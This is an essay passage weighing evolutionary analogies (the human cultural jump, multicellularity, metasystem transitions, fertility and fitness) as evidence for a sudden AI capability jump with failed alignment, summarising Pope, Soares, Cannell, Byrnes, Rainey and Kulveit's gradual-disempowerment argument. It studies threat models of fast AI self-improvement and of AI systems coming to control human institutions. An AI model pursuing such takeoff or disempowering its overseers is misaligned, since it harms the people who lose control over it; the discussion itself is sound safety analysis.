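On Pope's reading, Soares thinks the human jump was almost certain if $G$ is true and very unlikely otherwise. Pope thinks the loss of learning at death made a jump almost certain in either case, once culture could stop the loss. Suppose $G$ starts at 20% and would have guaranteed the jump. The result then depends on how likely the jump was without $G$:

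| Probability of the human jump if $G$ is false | Probability of $G$ after observing the jump |
|---|---|
| 5% | 83% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 100% | 20% |

Pope's title claims that evolution provides no evidence, which is strictly true only in the last row. His view that Mowshowitz's imaginary history is close to impossible is consistent with that row. But the causes of the human jump are too uncertain to justify such confidence that lost learning alone guaranteed it. An estimate nearer the 50% row is easier to defend, and it makes the human case modest evidence that AI capabilities will jump. This calculation doesn't address whether alignment would fail.

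Pope accepts that evolution and AI training share some causes. In both, more optimisation brings faster progress. But he argues that this shared cause has different effects because the rest of the causal structure differs. In AI training, larger runs will keep producing better models, much as they do already. In human prehistory, progress exploded because culture suddenly brought into use about a billion times more optimisation. A forecaster who already knows from AI research that more optimisation brings faster progress learns little from seeing it again in evolution.

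This explains how the human jump could have been sharp even if AI progress isn't, but it does not establish that AI progress will be smooth. Even if the human jump required a vast amount of lost learning that could be saved, we can't conclude from one case that every jump does.

### Is the threshold already behind us?

Cannell also expects no repeat of the human jump, but for a different reason. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he argues against "foom", Yudkowsky's idea of a takeoff in which an AI goes from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's within days or hours. Cannell writes that in some sense this has already happened, and "it was us". Language connected separate brains into tribes, nations and civilisations. He calls this a metasystem transition, Valentin Turchin's term for separate systems becoming one under a new, higher level of control.

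LLMs learn from recorded human thought, so they absorb an existing culture instead of having to build one from nothing as early humans did. Because Cannell thinks a learner can cross this threshold only once, he does not expect AIs to leave humans behind the way humans left apes behind. He still expects an enormous transformation, because AIs can run much faster than people and keep absorbing knowledge indefinitely.

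He also estimates how fast an AI could retrain itself. He puts the training of a human-level AI at between $10^{24}$ and $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. At the time, the world had fewer than a million of the best chips, each capable of about $10^{15}$ operations a second, so together they could do about $6 \times 10^{26}$ in a week. If each higher level of ability takes ten times as much training as the last, then on the upper estimate the first step above human level takes $10^{27}$ operations, which would take more than a week even if the AI controlled every chip.

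On the lower estimate, Cannell thinks the AI might rise three levels in a week, although by the same arithmetic the third level alone would take about 12 days. Companies have bought far more chips since 2023, which makes such a takeoff less implausible. The estimate is evidence only against a takeoff lasting days, and is compatible with one lasting a year or two.

A commenter on Cannell's essay complained that its arguments about efficiency would also have ruled out the rise of humans. Someone who knew that evolution had been refining brains for hundreds of millions of years might have expected no animal to pull far ahead of the others. Cannell can answer that the human transition was a special case, but then his forecast depends heavily on the assumption that no second transition of that kind will occur.

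Another commenter on Pope's essay drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. He suspected that above a certain level of understanding, all the text on the internet suddenly becomes much more useful to an AI, because it can choose what to study and combine it reliably. He imagined giving copies of himself aged 12 a thousand years to read the internet, and doubted that they would produce anything of value. He thought copies aged 19 would probably fail too, but might just do something extremely useful. Someone suggested in reply that companies would use older models to filter the training data for newer ones, which would spread the gain over several generations.

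### Copying and merging minds

People share only part of what they know. When an engineer dies, colleagues keep the drawings but lose the intuitions that the engineer couldn't put into words. In a discussion with Cannell, one critic argued that language is barely good enough for humans to have taken off, which leaves a lot of room for a better channel. An AI's developers can copy a trained network with all its skills, including those that nobody could describe. If they could also merge what different copies had learned, the copies would share much more knowledge.

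Cannell conceded that the human transition came in degrees, with writing, printing and computers each adding to what speech had begun. But he argued that humans will have put most of their important knowledge into a form that others can use by the time AI matches them, so the remaining gain is limited. He also expects a trade-off in hardware, because the most energy-efficient designs keep memory and computation in the same analogue circuits, which makes a network harder to copy. Another participant thought a few hundred engineers could solve the copying problem in a few years.

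Copying alone has not caused a jump so far, even though companies have run many identical copies of their models for years. Copies of one model all start with the same knowledge, so they gain little by sharing it. Merging could do more, because if a thousand copies each spent a month on a different subject, merging would give every copy their combined experience of about 83 years. Cannell's reply concerns knowledge that people have already recorded, so it does not cover the new things the copies would learn.

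### Generating, selecting and accumulating ideas

Pope and Cannell both emphasise how knowledge passes from one learner to another. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes argues that progress requires more than this, because people have to generate and share ideas, select the better ones, and build on those. LLMs take in vast quantities of human ideas, so in that respect they resemble humans more than chimpanzees. Pope infers that LLMs have no comparable jump ahead. Byrnes objects that this inference leaves out selecting ideas and building on them.

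The analogy he prefers to evolution compares the human genome with machine-learning code:

| Human intelligence | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Genome | Code for training and running a network |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained network |
| Evolution | Researchers' automated search for better settings or designs, if they do one |

In this comparison, a species whose genes have stopped changing corresponds to an AI whose developers have stopped editing its code. Humans 100,000 years ago had much the same anatomy and intelligence as people today, yet their descendants built spacecraft. An AI could similarly go far beyond its starting point without new code if it could keep generating, selecting and accumulating ideas.

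Byrnes adds that this process continues. He is confident that the world would change even more surprisingly over another 100,000 years, so he doesn't think the human case was only a one-time shift from no science to some science. Pope can accept continued change, since culture would keep preserving what people learn. But he has less reason to assume that an AI already has everything humans needed for such change.

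Selection is easiest when there is a reliable external check on the learner's ideas. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and the rules determined who had won each game. In mathematics, programs called proof assistants can check formal proofs. But no program can reliably check a theory in economics or a plan for a war. In such fields people rely partly on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they already know. People developed most of mathematics this way, long before proof assistants existed.

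Pope agrees that judgement matters. In a comment under his essay, he wrote that an AI can teach itself a subject if it is better at recognising good work than at producing it. It can generate many answers, score them and train on the best.

The quality of the judge matters. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which 10 are correct, 50 are wrong but convincing, and 940 are obviously wrong. A judge that rejects only the obvious failures keeps 60 proofs, so training on them might raise the model's success rate from 1% to about 17%. If its next proofs have the same mixture as those 60, the judge will accept them all and the improvement will stop. A proof assistant would reject the convincing failures as well. A human mathematician may also learn to spot them, because people's judgement improves with practice. Pope allows that a model's judgement might also improve as its work does.

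Pope treats new data as the main limit on how far an AI can go beyond human knowledge. Byrnes replies that discernment matters here too, because some scientists have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement by knowing what to measure and how to interpret it. Sometimes the necessary data has already been published, but nobody has analysed it well.

Byrnes imagines a cynic answering that fields without reliable tests, such as moral philosophy and economics, have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. He thinks this is partly true but much too strong. If the cynic were mostly right, AIs with human-like discernment would still advance quickly in mathematics and programming, but more slowly in most other subjects.

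In January 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available AIs did not have the full combination to any significant degree. A person who notices a mistake can change a belief permanently, and a scientific community can remove the mistake from its textbooks. An AI could correct itself within a conversation, but the correction did not change its weights. Byrnes acknowledged that unreleased models might already be doing better.

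In an earlier comment under Pope's essay, Byrnes proposed that a fast takeoff might begin when someone gets a generally capable AI to keep improving its own weights in this way. AlphaZero became superhuman at its games within days. Another commenter replied that such learning is one possible improvement among many, and saw no particular reason for it to arrive in one leap. Byrnes's argument therefore makes a further jump in AI more plausible than Pope allows, but gives less support for a sudden one.

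### Has reinforcement learning brought back the two levels?

When Pope wrote his essay in 2023, developers trained LLMs mainly to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in human text. Since OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in late 2024, reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning has become a major part of training. The model writes out its reasoning on a problem with a known answer, a program checks the model's answer, and training adjusts the weights to make successful reasoning more likely. According to Byrnes, this training improved performance on new problems in science and mathematics, though he had heard that the models became slightly worse at poetry.

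A commenter asked whether extremely long chains of reasoning come close to meeting Pope's conditions for an evolution-style turn. They resemble those conditions somewhat, because the model reasons a great deal for each change to its weights, as a brain takes many steps for each step of natural selection. The program also checks only whether the answer is right, so the reward is not based on human values.

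In an invented example, a model makes 60 attempts at each of 500 problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, so it produces 300 million tokens before its weights change. That is about a quarter of Pope's 1.26 billion brain updates per generation. But Pope counted the updates in a single brain, whereas these attempts run separately and cannot learn from one another. The number to compare with his could therefore be 300 million or only 10,000, depending on whether one counts all the attempts or just one.

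Another participant in the discussion pointed out two differences between evolution and AI training. Natural selection depends on how many offspring an animal leaves, and has almost no way to use what the animal saw or thought, whereas developers can supervise a model's inner process by reading its chain of reasoning and rewarding or penalising the contents. Also, a newborn animal has to learn nearly everything afresh, while each attempt in AI training starts from a model that has already learned from human text, including a good deal about what people value.

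The waste has partly returned. A grade of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so a model trained on that grade retains little of what it worked out over 10,000 tokens of reasoning. This loss is small when the problems have known answers, because the reasoning seldom contains anything new to people. It matters more when AIs work on open problems, since a discovery may be lost at the end of a session unless somebody records it or trains a later model on it. AI agents that kept their findings and built on one another's would preserve more. But people already save some of this work by publishing it, and the more they save, the less remains for an AI to recover in one sudden jump.

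## What does the step from single cells to multicellular bodies show?

Cannell calls the rise of human culture a metasystem transition, which puts it in the same class as the origin of animals and plants. Biologists know much more about how multicellular bodies began than about how culture did, because organisms at several intermediate stages are still alive and researchers can reproduce the first stage in a test tube.

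### Control and reproduction

Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-American cyberneticist, developed the idea of a metasystem transition in the 1970s. By his definition, a metasystem forms when "a number of systems become integrated so that a new level of control emerges". A free-living cell moves in response to its own chemistry. In a body, a muscle cell contracts when a nerve signals it to, and one brain directs all the muscles. Turchin's other examples include self-copying molecules and human society. organism.earth's *Metasystem Transition* adds simple neural circuits that assemble into a reflective mind.

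The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published a related idea in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas summarises it in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* In a major evolutionary transition, units that once reproduced alone come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. They also divide labour among themselves, and new ways of storing and transmitting information arise to support the whole. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed eight such transitions:

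| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Self-copying molecules | Populations of molecules inside compartments |
| Separate genes | Genes linked in chromosomes |
| RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, as both gene and enzyme | DNA for genes and proteins for enzymes |
| Simple cells, such as bacteria | Complex cells with a nucleus |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations |
| Single-celled organisms | Animals, plants and fungi |
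| Solitary individuals | Colonies with non-breeding castes, such as ants |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language |

Agüera y Arcas considers the two ideas very similar, and for animal bodies they do describe the same event. But Turchin requires a new level of control, while the biologists require a new unit of reproduction, and a group can have one without the other. An army has a new level of control because generals direct thousands of soldiers, but armies do not reproduce. A clump of yeast cells may reproduce by splitting into smaller clumps, even though no cell directs the others.

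Human society clearly qualifies as a metasystem, but it is doubtful whether it belongs on the biologists' list, where Maynard Smith and Szathmáry put it. People divide labour and have language, but they still reproduce as couples rather than as whole societies. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey applies the strict requirement that wholes count as new individuals only if they themselves vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, so that natural selection can act on them. In an earlier version of the paper, he names language as the best cultural example of something that arose within a lineage and became indispensable to it, but concludes that it did not produce a new individual.

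### From one cell to a body

*Volvox* and related green algae show the main steps. *Chlamydomonas* lives as a single cell. In *Gonium*, the daughter cells stay together after division and form a plate of 8 or 16 similar cells. *Volvox carteri* is a hollow ball with about 16 large cells that reproduce and about 2,000 small cells that keep the ball moving. The small cells never divide, and they die after a few days.

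Natural selection can favour this sacrifice because the cells of one ball are clones. In 1964 William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping a relative will spread:

$$rB > C$$

Here $r$ is the relatedness of the helper to the relative, $B$ is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and $C$ is the number the helper gives up. Between clones $r$ is 1, so a cell that gives up one descendant so that its sister can have 1.5 more increases the number of copies of its genes that are passed on. Even a very large benefit doesn't make up for the helper's loss when the two are strangers, because $r$ is then close to zero.

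The slime mould *Dictyostelium* builds a body in a riskier way. When food runs out, separate amoebae crawl together, and about a fifth of them die forming a stalk that lifts the others, which become spores. The amoebae may be unrelated, and some strains gain at the expense of the rest by contributing less than their share to the stalk.

Such cheats threaten clonal bodies too, because cells mutate. Suppose 1% of the cells in a body stop working for it and leave 10% more descendants in each cell generation than the others. The ratio of cheats to other cells grows by a factor of 1.1 each time, so after $n$ generations it is

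$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 1.1^{\,n}$$

Half the cells are cheats after about 48 generations. A fertilised egg needs about 45 rounds of doubling to produce as many cells as an adult human has, so a large body needs a way to limit cheats.

Most animals and plants begin each generation as a single cell, which limits the damage from cheating mutations. A new body starts with such a mutation in either all its cells or none, and a body made entirely of cheats is unlikely to survive. For example, when *Volvox* have a fault in a gene called *regA*, their small cells swim at first but then lose their flagella, grow and start reproducing, and the ball of cells can no longer swim properly.

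Bodies also suppress harmful cells within a lifetime. Damaged cells can kill themselves, and the immune system destroys some that do not. The gene *TP53* stops damaged cells from dividing. Humans carry one copy, while elephants, which have far more cells, carry about 20.

Cancer develops when a body fails to police its own cells. It usually dies with its host, but Rainey describes a few cancers that have survived by spreading to other animals. One spreads between dogs when they mate, another between Tasmanian devils, and others between shellfish. Each began as the cells of one animal and has since evolved as a separate lineage over many generations. So parts of a body can become independent again, though as parasites rather than free-living organisms like their ancestors.

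Cheats may also have helped the first bodies to reproduce. In experiments that Katrin Hammerschmidt, Rainey and others reported in 2014, cells of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* made a glue that held them in a mat on the surface of a liquid. Some mutant cheats stopped making glue and could swim away. The researchers let some groups reproduce through these mutants, whose descendants had to evolve the glue again to form new mats. Over many rounds, selection made these groups better at producing new groups, even though their individual cells became worse at multiplying.

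### Yeast in a test tube

In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2012), Ratcliff and colleagues tested how hard the first step is. They grew ten populations of brewer's yeast, which normally lives as single cells, in tubes of shaken liquid. Each day they let the cells settle briefly and moved only the fastest-sinking ones to a fresh tube. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so this favoured any mutation that kept cells together.

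Within 60 days, branching clumps shaped like snowflakes had taken over in all ten populations. The clumps formed when daughter cells stayed attached to their mothers, not when separate cells gathered, so the cells in each clump were genetically identical apart from at most a few new mutations. Clumps reproduced by shedding smaller clumps, which had to grow before they could do the same. As the experiment continued, more cells died early. The researchers suggested that dead cells acted as break points where a clump could divide, which would be a simple division of labour.

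Yeast may have evolved multicellularity easily because its ancestors probably included multicellular fungi, and because disabling a single gene, *ACE2*, is enough to stop daughter cells from separating. In 2019 Matthew Herron and others exposed five populations of *Chlamydomonas*, which has no known multicellular ancestor, to a predator that eats single cells. Two of the populations evolved multicellular forms within 750 generations, so the yeast result is unlikely to have depended entirely on the species' history.

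Ratcliff's laboratory then ran a much longer selection experiment on yeast, which Ozan Bozdag, Ratcliff and colleagues described in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (2023). It lasted 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations, and included five populations that could not use oxygen and ten that could. All five that could not use oxygen evolved clumps visible to the naked eye. These clumps contained hundreds of thousands of cells and were about 20,000 times larger and 10,000 times tougher than their ancestors. The clumps that used oxygen stayed microscopic, probably because oxygen reached only their outer layers and the cells inside larger clumps would have starved.

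The larger clumps were tough because the cells had become longer and the branches had grown around one another, so breaking one branch no longer split the clump. Both the cells and their organisation had therefore changed. None of the clumps evolved anything like a nervous system, so they became new units of reproduction without acquiring much central control.

Multicellular life has evolved from single cells at least 25 times, according to a 2007 review by Richard Grosberg and Richard Strathmann subtitled "a minor major transition?". Large bodies with many kinds of cell have evolved only about six times by a common count, including in animals, land plants and brown seaweeds. The experiments show that cells can start living together within months when selection favors it, which helps explain why multicellularity has evolved so often. They explain less about the origin of large bodies, because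 snowflake yeast is far simpler than an animal.

### Brains joined by language

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell describes the human transition as "brains networking together" through language. The comparison with cells is implied by Turchin's term "metasystem transition", since the body is the standard example of a metasystem, and Cannell does not argue for it. Turchin also makes the link to language, which he calls a common extension of the brains of everyone in a society and a model of reality that they all work to improve.

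*Wouldn’t that require solving alignment in itself, though?*, a comment in the same debate, uses the biology more directly by describing individual brains as "disposable somas". A soma is the part of a body that leaves no descendants, like the small cells of *Volvox*. The commenter means that evolution gave people altruistic feelings towards relatives because relatives share genes. This explains cooperation within families, but language also lets people learn from strangers and from authors who died centuries ago. Under Hamilton's rule, people have little reason to be altruistic towards either.

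Cannell uses the idea to explain how human power could jump without a similar jump in human brains. A nerve cell has mostly the same internal machinery as an amoeba and is no better at surviving. An animal is more capable than an amoeba mainly because of how its cells are arranged. Cannell argues that the decisive change in humans was similarly in how brains were connected to each other.

Cannell defends this distinction against a critic who proposed larger skulls as another route to a jump. He replies that a brain limited to one lifetime of experience gains less and less from extra size, and that sharing knowledge removes that limit. He calls the change a shift to "a fundemental new scaling equation" (his spelling). In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope likewise treats the improvement of individual brains as smooth.

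Agüera y Arcas uses examples from daily life to argue that individuals are "only smart-ish" and that humanity is already collectively superintelligent. A random city dweller probably cannot explain how a flush toilet works. In a 2006 study by Rebecca Lawson, most participants could not correctly draw the frame, pedals and chain of a bicycle, even if they owned one and rode it often. Yet cities are full of working toilets and bicycles, because different people know different parts of what is needed.

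The step from single cells to multicellular bodies supports the claim that organisation matters enormously, but not that it was the only thing to change. Yeast cells became longer as their clumps grew. Similarly, the case of Gua the chimpanzee suggests that human brains had to be able to learn language before language could connect them. Cannell's comparison works best for the last 10,000 years, when human power grew immensely but brains changed little.

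### Subject to the whole

The comparison can also be a warning. When cells formed bodies, the bodies were more powerful than any single cell, and the cells came to serve them. Skin cells, for example, die on schedule to form a protective layer. If humans and AI are becoming parts of something larger, people might end up serving it in the same way, and it could prosper even if they were not free or well.

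Soares's 2022 essay compares humans with chimpanzees and does not make this argument. Rainey comes closer to it. He observes that in past transitions the lower-level units gave up much of their autonomy, and he expects that selection could make humans and AI increasingly dependent on each other. But he presents this as a possible course of evolution and does not predict that it would be bad for people. Turchin also foresaw that people might merge into "human super-beings" with directly connected nervous systems, but he was writing about people joined to other people, not to AI.

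The geologist Peter Haff applied a similar view to technology as a whole. He uses the word *technosphere* for the worldwide network of systems that extract energy, move goods and keep governments running. A passage of his in *Hierarchical Transitions + the Rules of the Technosphere* calls people the "human constituents" of a civilisation that could not exist without this network. Elsewhere Haff proposed rules for life inside the technosphere. According to these rules, most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems, but they have to perform some of the tasks that keep them going. In return, the systems must provide conditions in which most people can survive and work.

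That last rule holds only while the systems need people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others, describes what could happen if they no longer do. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not function without human workers, taxpayers and audiences. If AI takes over these roles, the institutions could continue to grow while responding less and less to what people want. The argument does not depend on the comparison with cells, but it describes a whole whose interests override those of its human parts. The harm could occur even if each AI does what its owner asks, because it would come from how the whole system is organised.

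Cannell and Kulveit and his co-authors draw opposite lessons from the same biological event. Cannell sees the transition as past, with people on the winning side, while Kulveit and his co-authors think the parts may yet lose control. Biology can help test what both views assume about how fast transitions happen, what becomes of the parts, and whether one transition makes another likely.

### How fast are transitions?

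The yeast took two months to form clumps and about 600 days to form visible ones. In nature, complex cells existed at least 1.6 billion years ago, but the oldest widely accepted animal fossils are less than 600 million years old. If cells can evolve to stay together so easily, something else must have delayed animals for a billion years. Likely causes include a shortage of oxygen, as in the yeast, and the time needed to evolve reliable ways of controlling cells.

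A transition can thus start quickly and slow down in the middle, which makes multicellular bodies a poor precedent for a sudden jump in AI. They are an equally poor precedent for slow change, since companies design AI systems deliberately and do not have to wait for mutations.

Agüera y Arcas argues that transitions have been speeding up because each one produces better learners, which combine more easily into something that learns better still. He extends the original list of eight with farming, cities, industrialisation and possibly electrification and AI, all within about 12,000 years. He denies that this acceleration appears only because we know less about the distant past.

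His explanation is plausible for culture, which changes much faster than genes. But the standard for inclusion gets looser as the list approaches the present. In the early cases, the parts lost the ability to reproduce alone. A New Yorker may be unable to live in a forest, but can still have a child without the rest of New York reproducing too. Applying the strict standard throughout would remove most of the recent entries, and most of the acceleration with them. If every great increase in interdependence counted instead, the list would probably gain many early entries too, such as the first forests and coral reefs.

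### Do the parts keep their interests?

The small cells of *Volvox* lose almost nothing in evolutionary terms by dying, because the reproductive cells carry the same genes. Human beings are not clones of one another, so natural selection has never merged their interests so completely. This is one reason why societies need police and elections and the cells of a healthy liver do not. It is also a reason to doubt that people will willingly become like cells in a body, although something more powerful could still treat them that way.

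The interests of a body's cells and genes never align completely with those of the whole body. In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, one participant mentions virus-like genes that copy themselves at the expense of the cell or organism that carries them. Selection on larger groups partly holds these genes back. Cancers and selfish genes show that the compromise between the parts and the whole must be constantly enforced.

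A union of unrelated partners is a closer match for humans and AI than a body made of clones. Biologists call such a union an *egalitarian* transition, and a union of relatives a *fraternal* one. The main egalitarian example is the complex cell, which began when one microbe took another inside it. The inner microbe became the mitochondrion, the structure that supplies most of the cell's energy. Mitochondria have been extremely successful in number of copies, since a human cell may contain hundreds. But human mitochondria have only 37 genes left, whereas free-living bacteria of the same broad group usually have well over a thousand. Most of the mitochondrion's other genes were lost or moved to the nucleus, where the host's genes are.

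The example of mitochondria suggests that the survival or numbers of the parts don't prove that their interests have been preserved. People might similarly remain numerous and well fed in a world run by AI systems, yet have little say in it. The comparison is limited because a mitochondrion has no wishes that a cell could frustrate. Natural selection explains why a part is useful to the whole, but it doesn't explain whether a person in that position would be content.

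When parts depend on a whole, the whole gains power over them. Agüera y Arcas illustrates this with an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion in space that could destroy most electronics across the United States. The Pirahã, a people of the Amazon who can live in the forest without tools, would not notice. In 1924 the United States would have coped, since only half its homes had electricity. Today water, food and transport would fail together and very many people would die, so Americans could not simply leave the system if they came to dislike it.

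Policing can also protect the slower-evolving partner from the faster one. Rainey expects that if AIs evolved as independent lineages, their interests could diverge from people's, and people would then need ways to punish bad partners or choose good ones. The blogger charlesrw, in *charlesrw's shortform*, finds the immune system encouraging because a body can devote whole organs to fighting microbes that evolve much faster than it does. charlesrw admits to knowing immunology mainly from a few online videos, and the comparison leaves out that animals had hundreds of millions of years to evolve these defences and that many died along the way.

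### Does one transition predict the next?

Cannell's rule that the human transition happens only once does not hold for evolutionary transitions in general. Multicellular bodies evolved at least 25 times, while the complex cell seems to have evolved only once. One transition can also make another possible without making it probable. Ant colonies could not exist without multicellular animals, but most animals never formed colonies with sterile workers. Bacteria have remained single cells for more than three billion years and still thrive.

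One commenter on Cannell's post doubts that even the human jump happened only once. The commenter argues that people had fire and stone tools for a very long time before farming, and that a few new ways of thinking in Renaissance Europe then greatly sped up the world's development without any genetic change. Cannell replies that such improvements happened outside human brains. This reply weakens his case. He attributes the original jump to connections between brains rather than to any new feature inside them, so he cannot dismiss later jumps for being external.

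Another commenter defends him by distinguishing between the ability to accumulate culture and what people have accumulated since. On this view, writing and calculus are improvements within the regime that began with that ability, and no further regime exists. This classification may be correct, but it provides little reassurance, because a change within the regime, such as industrialisation, can still transform the world in two centuries.

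If organisation was what made humans powerful, better organisation might lead to another jump. A third commenter points out that civilisation is young, that people have tried very few ways of cooperating in the millions, and that all of them had to work with selfish humans. An AI might find a much better design. Nobody knows how much room for improvement there is, and Cannell does not address this in his arguments about the efficiency of brains and chips. His use of the metasystem idea therefore makes a further jump harder to rule out.

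### Are humans and AI forming a new individual?

Agüera y Arcas believes the next transition has begun. Until the 2020s, machines stored information and followed fixed programs, while people did the complex prediction. He compares the older control systems in dams and cars to the simple nerve net of *Hydra*, a small pond animal. He expects that brain-like predictors will soon outnumber people and will run far faster than nervous systems. He sees AI as a partnership between existing human and electronic parts, much as the Industrial Revolution was one between humans and heat engines.

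Turchin's definition of a transition requires a new level of control, which AI systems that coordinate large organisations might provide. It is premature to call AI a transition by the biologists' definition. Humans can reproduce without AI, and AI models do not reproduce in the usual sense, because companies build and copy them.

Rainey keeps the biological standard and describes three routes by which humans and AI could meet it. He calls a transition *autogenic* when the new component comes from within a lineage, unlike the ancestor of the mitochondrion, which joined from outside. AI would be such a component because people make it.

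In the first case, powerful AI systems persist and influence human evolution but do not reproduce. Companies retrain them, and useful changes carry over to the next version. Rainey thinks today's LLMs broadly fit this description. They may affect who prospers and who has children, but they do not create a new individual, because no human–AI pair produces further pairs. This is not evidence of safety, however, since a system could control human affairs indefinitely without ever taking part in a shared life cycle. A metasystem in Turchin's sense could therefore arise without anything biologists would count as a transition.

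On the second route, AIs reproduce and evolve as lineages of their own and then enter partnerships with people, as microbes did when they formed the complex cell. The partners would start with separate interests, and this is the route where Rainey expects conflict and a need for policing.

The third is Rainey's clearest case of an autogenic transition. Suppose the law gave every child an AI system derived from the ones its parents used, including what those systems had learned. Each pairing of a family and its AI would then produce new pairings of the same kind. If some pairings did better than others and passed on their advantage, natural selection could act on the pairings. The AI would not have to enter the human body or genome. Rainey's earlier version calls this a *synthetic endosymbiosis*, after the biological term for one organism living inside another. He notes that people already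 hand on devices, subscriptions and settings, though for now this is ordinary cultural transmission.

The proposal is logically sound, but selection of this sort would be very slow. Breeders estimate the change in one generation with the formula

$$R = h^2 S$$

where $S$ is how far the successful parents exceed the average, and $h^2$, the heritability, is the share of that advantage that their offspring inherit. As an invented example, suppose that pairings average 100 on some measure of success, that those leaving the most children average 110, and that heritability is 0.3. The next generation then averages 103. This takes about 25 years, during which companies would have replaced their AI models many times.

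Each replacement also interferes with inheritance. If a child's assistant were built on the newest model on the market and kept nothing from the parents' assistant, the heritability of its contribution would be close to zero, and selection on families could not shape it. Rainey's third route would therefore need strong institutions to preserve each family's AI when better products are available. At present, the companies that design AI models influence what those models become far more than any family does.

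## Did human motives stay true to natural selection?

In a sharp left turn, an AI's capabilities jump and its alignment fails. Soares's main example of such a failure is human motives. Apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because they enjoy it. Both habits serve their inclusive genetic fitness, but no ape could understand why. People eventually worked it out, but Soares observes in his 2022 essay that they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who took away their enjoyment of good food and told them to calculate their fitness instead.

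Yudkowsky had made the general point years earlier in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. Human taste buds suited ancestors who ate apples and roast rabbit and often came close to starving. People now have the same taste buds in a world of cheap chocolate. Soares expects an AI's motives to be similar stand-ins, which lead to the behaviour its designers want only while its circumstances resemble its training.

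In October 2022 Soares defended the example in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that finds safe places and food more efficiently. Soares would refuse, though a being that cared only about fitness would accept. He also asks whether parents would stop loving children who exchanged their DNA for silicon. Most presumably would not, so they love the child rather than the genome.

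He makes two separate claims. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that people regularly give up some fitness for other things they value. The second is that the future would not be very good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way people care about fitness. His reason for the second is that a slight mismatch between two goals tends to grow when something powerful pursues one of them to an extreme. The human example supports the first claim well, but it supports the second only if human behaviour has departed far from what natural selection favoured, which Cannell denies.

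### Counting people

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell measures natural selection's success by the number of copies of a species' genes, regardless of what people are trying to do. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he says, humans score more than 10,000.

Population figures roughly support this. There are about 8.3 billion people, compared with an estimated 170,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees and about 100,000 Bornean orangutans. Even on the higher estimate, there are some 28,000 people for every chimpanzee. The comparison slightly overstates human success, because people have reduced the other apes' numbers by hunting them and clearing their forests. If there were a million chimpanzees in 1900, as conservationists often suggest, there are about 8,300 people today for every chimpanzee alive then.

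Almost all of this success is recent. Before farming there were perhaps five million people, which may have been only a few times the number of chimpanzees. This timing supports Cannell's view, because human numbers grew rapidly after people had left the conditions in which their drives evolved. If Soares's argument is right, we would expect those drives to have served people's genes less well by then.

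However, the United Nations estimated in 2024 that women worldwide were having 2.3 children on average, down from about five in the 1960s. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, and more than half of all countries were below that. South Korea's rate was about 0.75. The world's population is still growing, but the UN expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

Rich and educated people, who have the most choice about family size, tend to have fewer children. Several of Cannell's commenters take this as a sign of where human motives lead once people can act on them. Others reply that natural selection will correct the trend, because people who want large families will leave more descendants.

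How far natural selection corrects the trend toward smaller families depends on whether children have families of similar size to their parents'. Suppose that 1% of a population averages four children per woman and the rest average 1.6. If all children keep their parents' habits, the high-fertility group makes up half the population after five generations, or about 125 years. But if 40% of the group's children adopt the majority's habits in each generation, its share never exceeds a third. One commenter thinks culture affects family size more than genes do, and that even strongly traditional communities have had fewer children as their countries grew richer.

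Cannell does not count predictions of decline as evidence, since nobody has observed the decline yet. He would consider even a future with only a few million biological humans a partial success, because the failure he has in mind is extinction. He adds that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, archaeologists should have found traces of vanished civilisations, built by dinosaurs or elephants for example. But a commenter points out that such traces may be missing because intelligent species are rare, so few had the chance to fail.

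The measure is also an odd guide to AI. Another commenter suggests judging species by total body mass, and notes that cattle would then outrank humans because people breed them for food. Like mitochondria, cattle are numerous but do not control how they live.

### Gene A and gene B

A commenter called TekhneMakre raises a different objection, that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes with many copies. The commenter imagines two genes in one species. Carriers of gene A have slightly more offspring than other animals, but each copy of A slightly reduces everyone's offspring, carriers included. Gene B has the opposite effects, so it puts its carriers at a slight disadvantage but helps the whole species.

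To put invented numbers on this, let $p$ be the share of animals that carry A. Let carriers have 5% more offspring than non-carriers ($s = 0.05$), and let A reduce everyone's offspring by up to 20% as it spreads ($c = 0.2$). A non-carrier then leaves $1-cp$ offspring on average and a carrier leaves $(1+s)(1-cp)$. If offspring inherit the gene from a single parent, its share in the next generation is

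$$p' = \frac{p(1+s)(1-cp)}{p(1+s)(1-cp)+(1-p)(1-cp)} = \frac{p(1+s)}{1+sp}$$

The harm, $1-cp$, appears in every term and cancels out, so it does not affect selection, however large it is. The standard equation in *A Visual Guide*, a teaching page on selection, likewise divides by the population's mean fitness, so only differences between its members affect selection.

| | Carriers' offspring compared with non-carriers' | Offspring per animal if nobody carries the gene | Offspring per animal if everybody does |
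|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 5% more | 1.00 | 0.84 |
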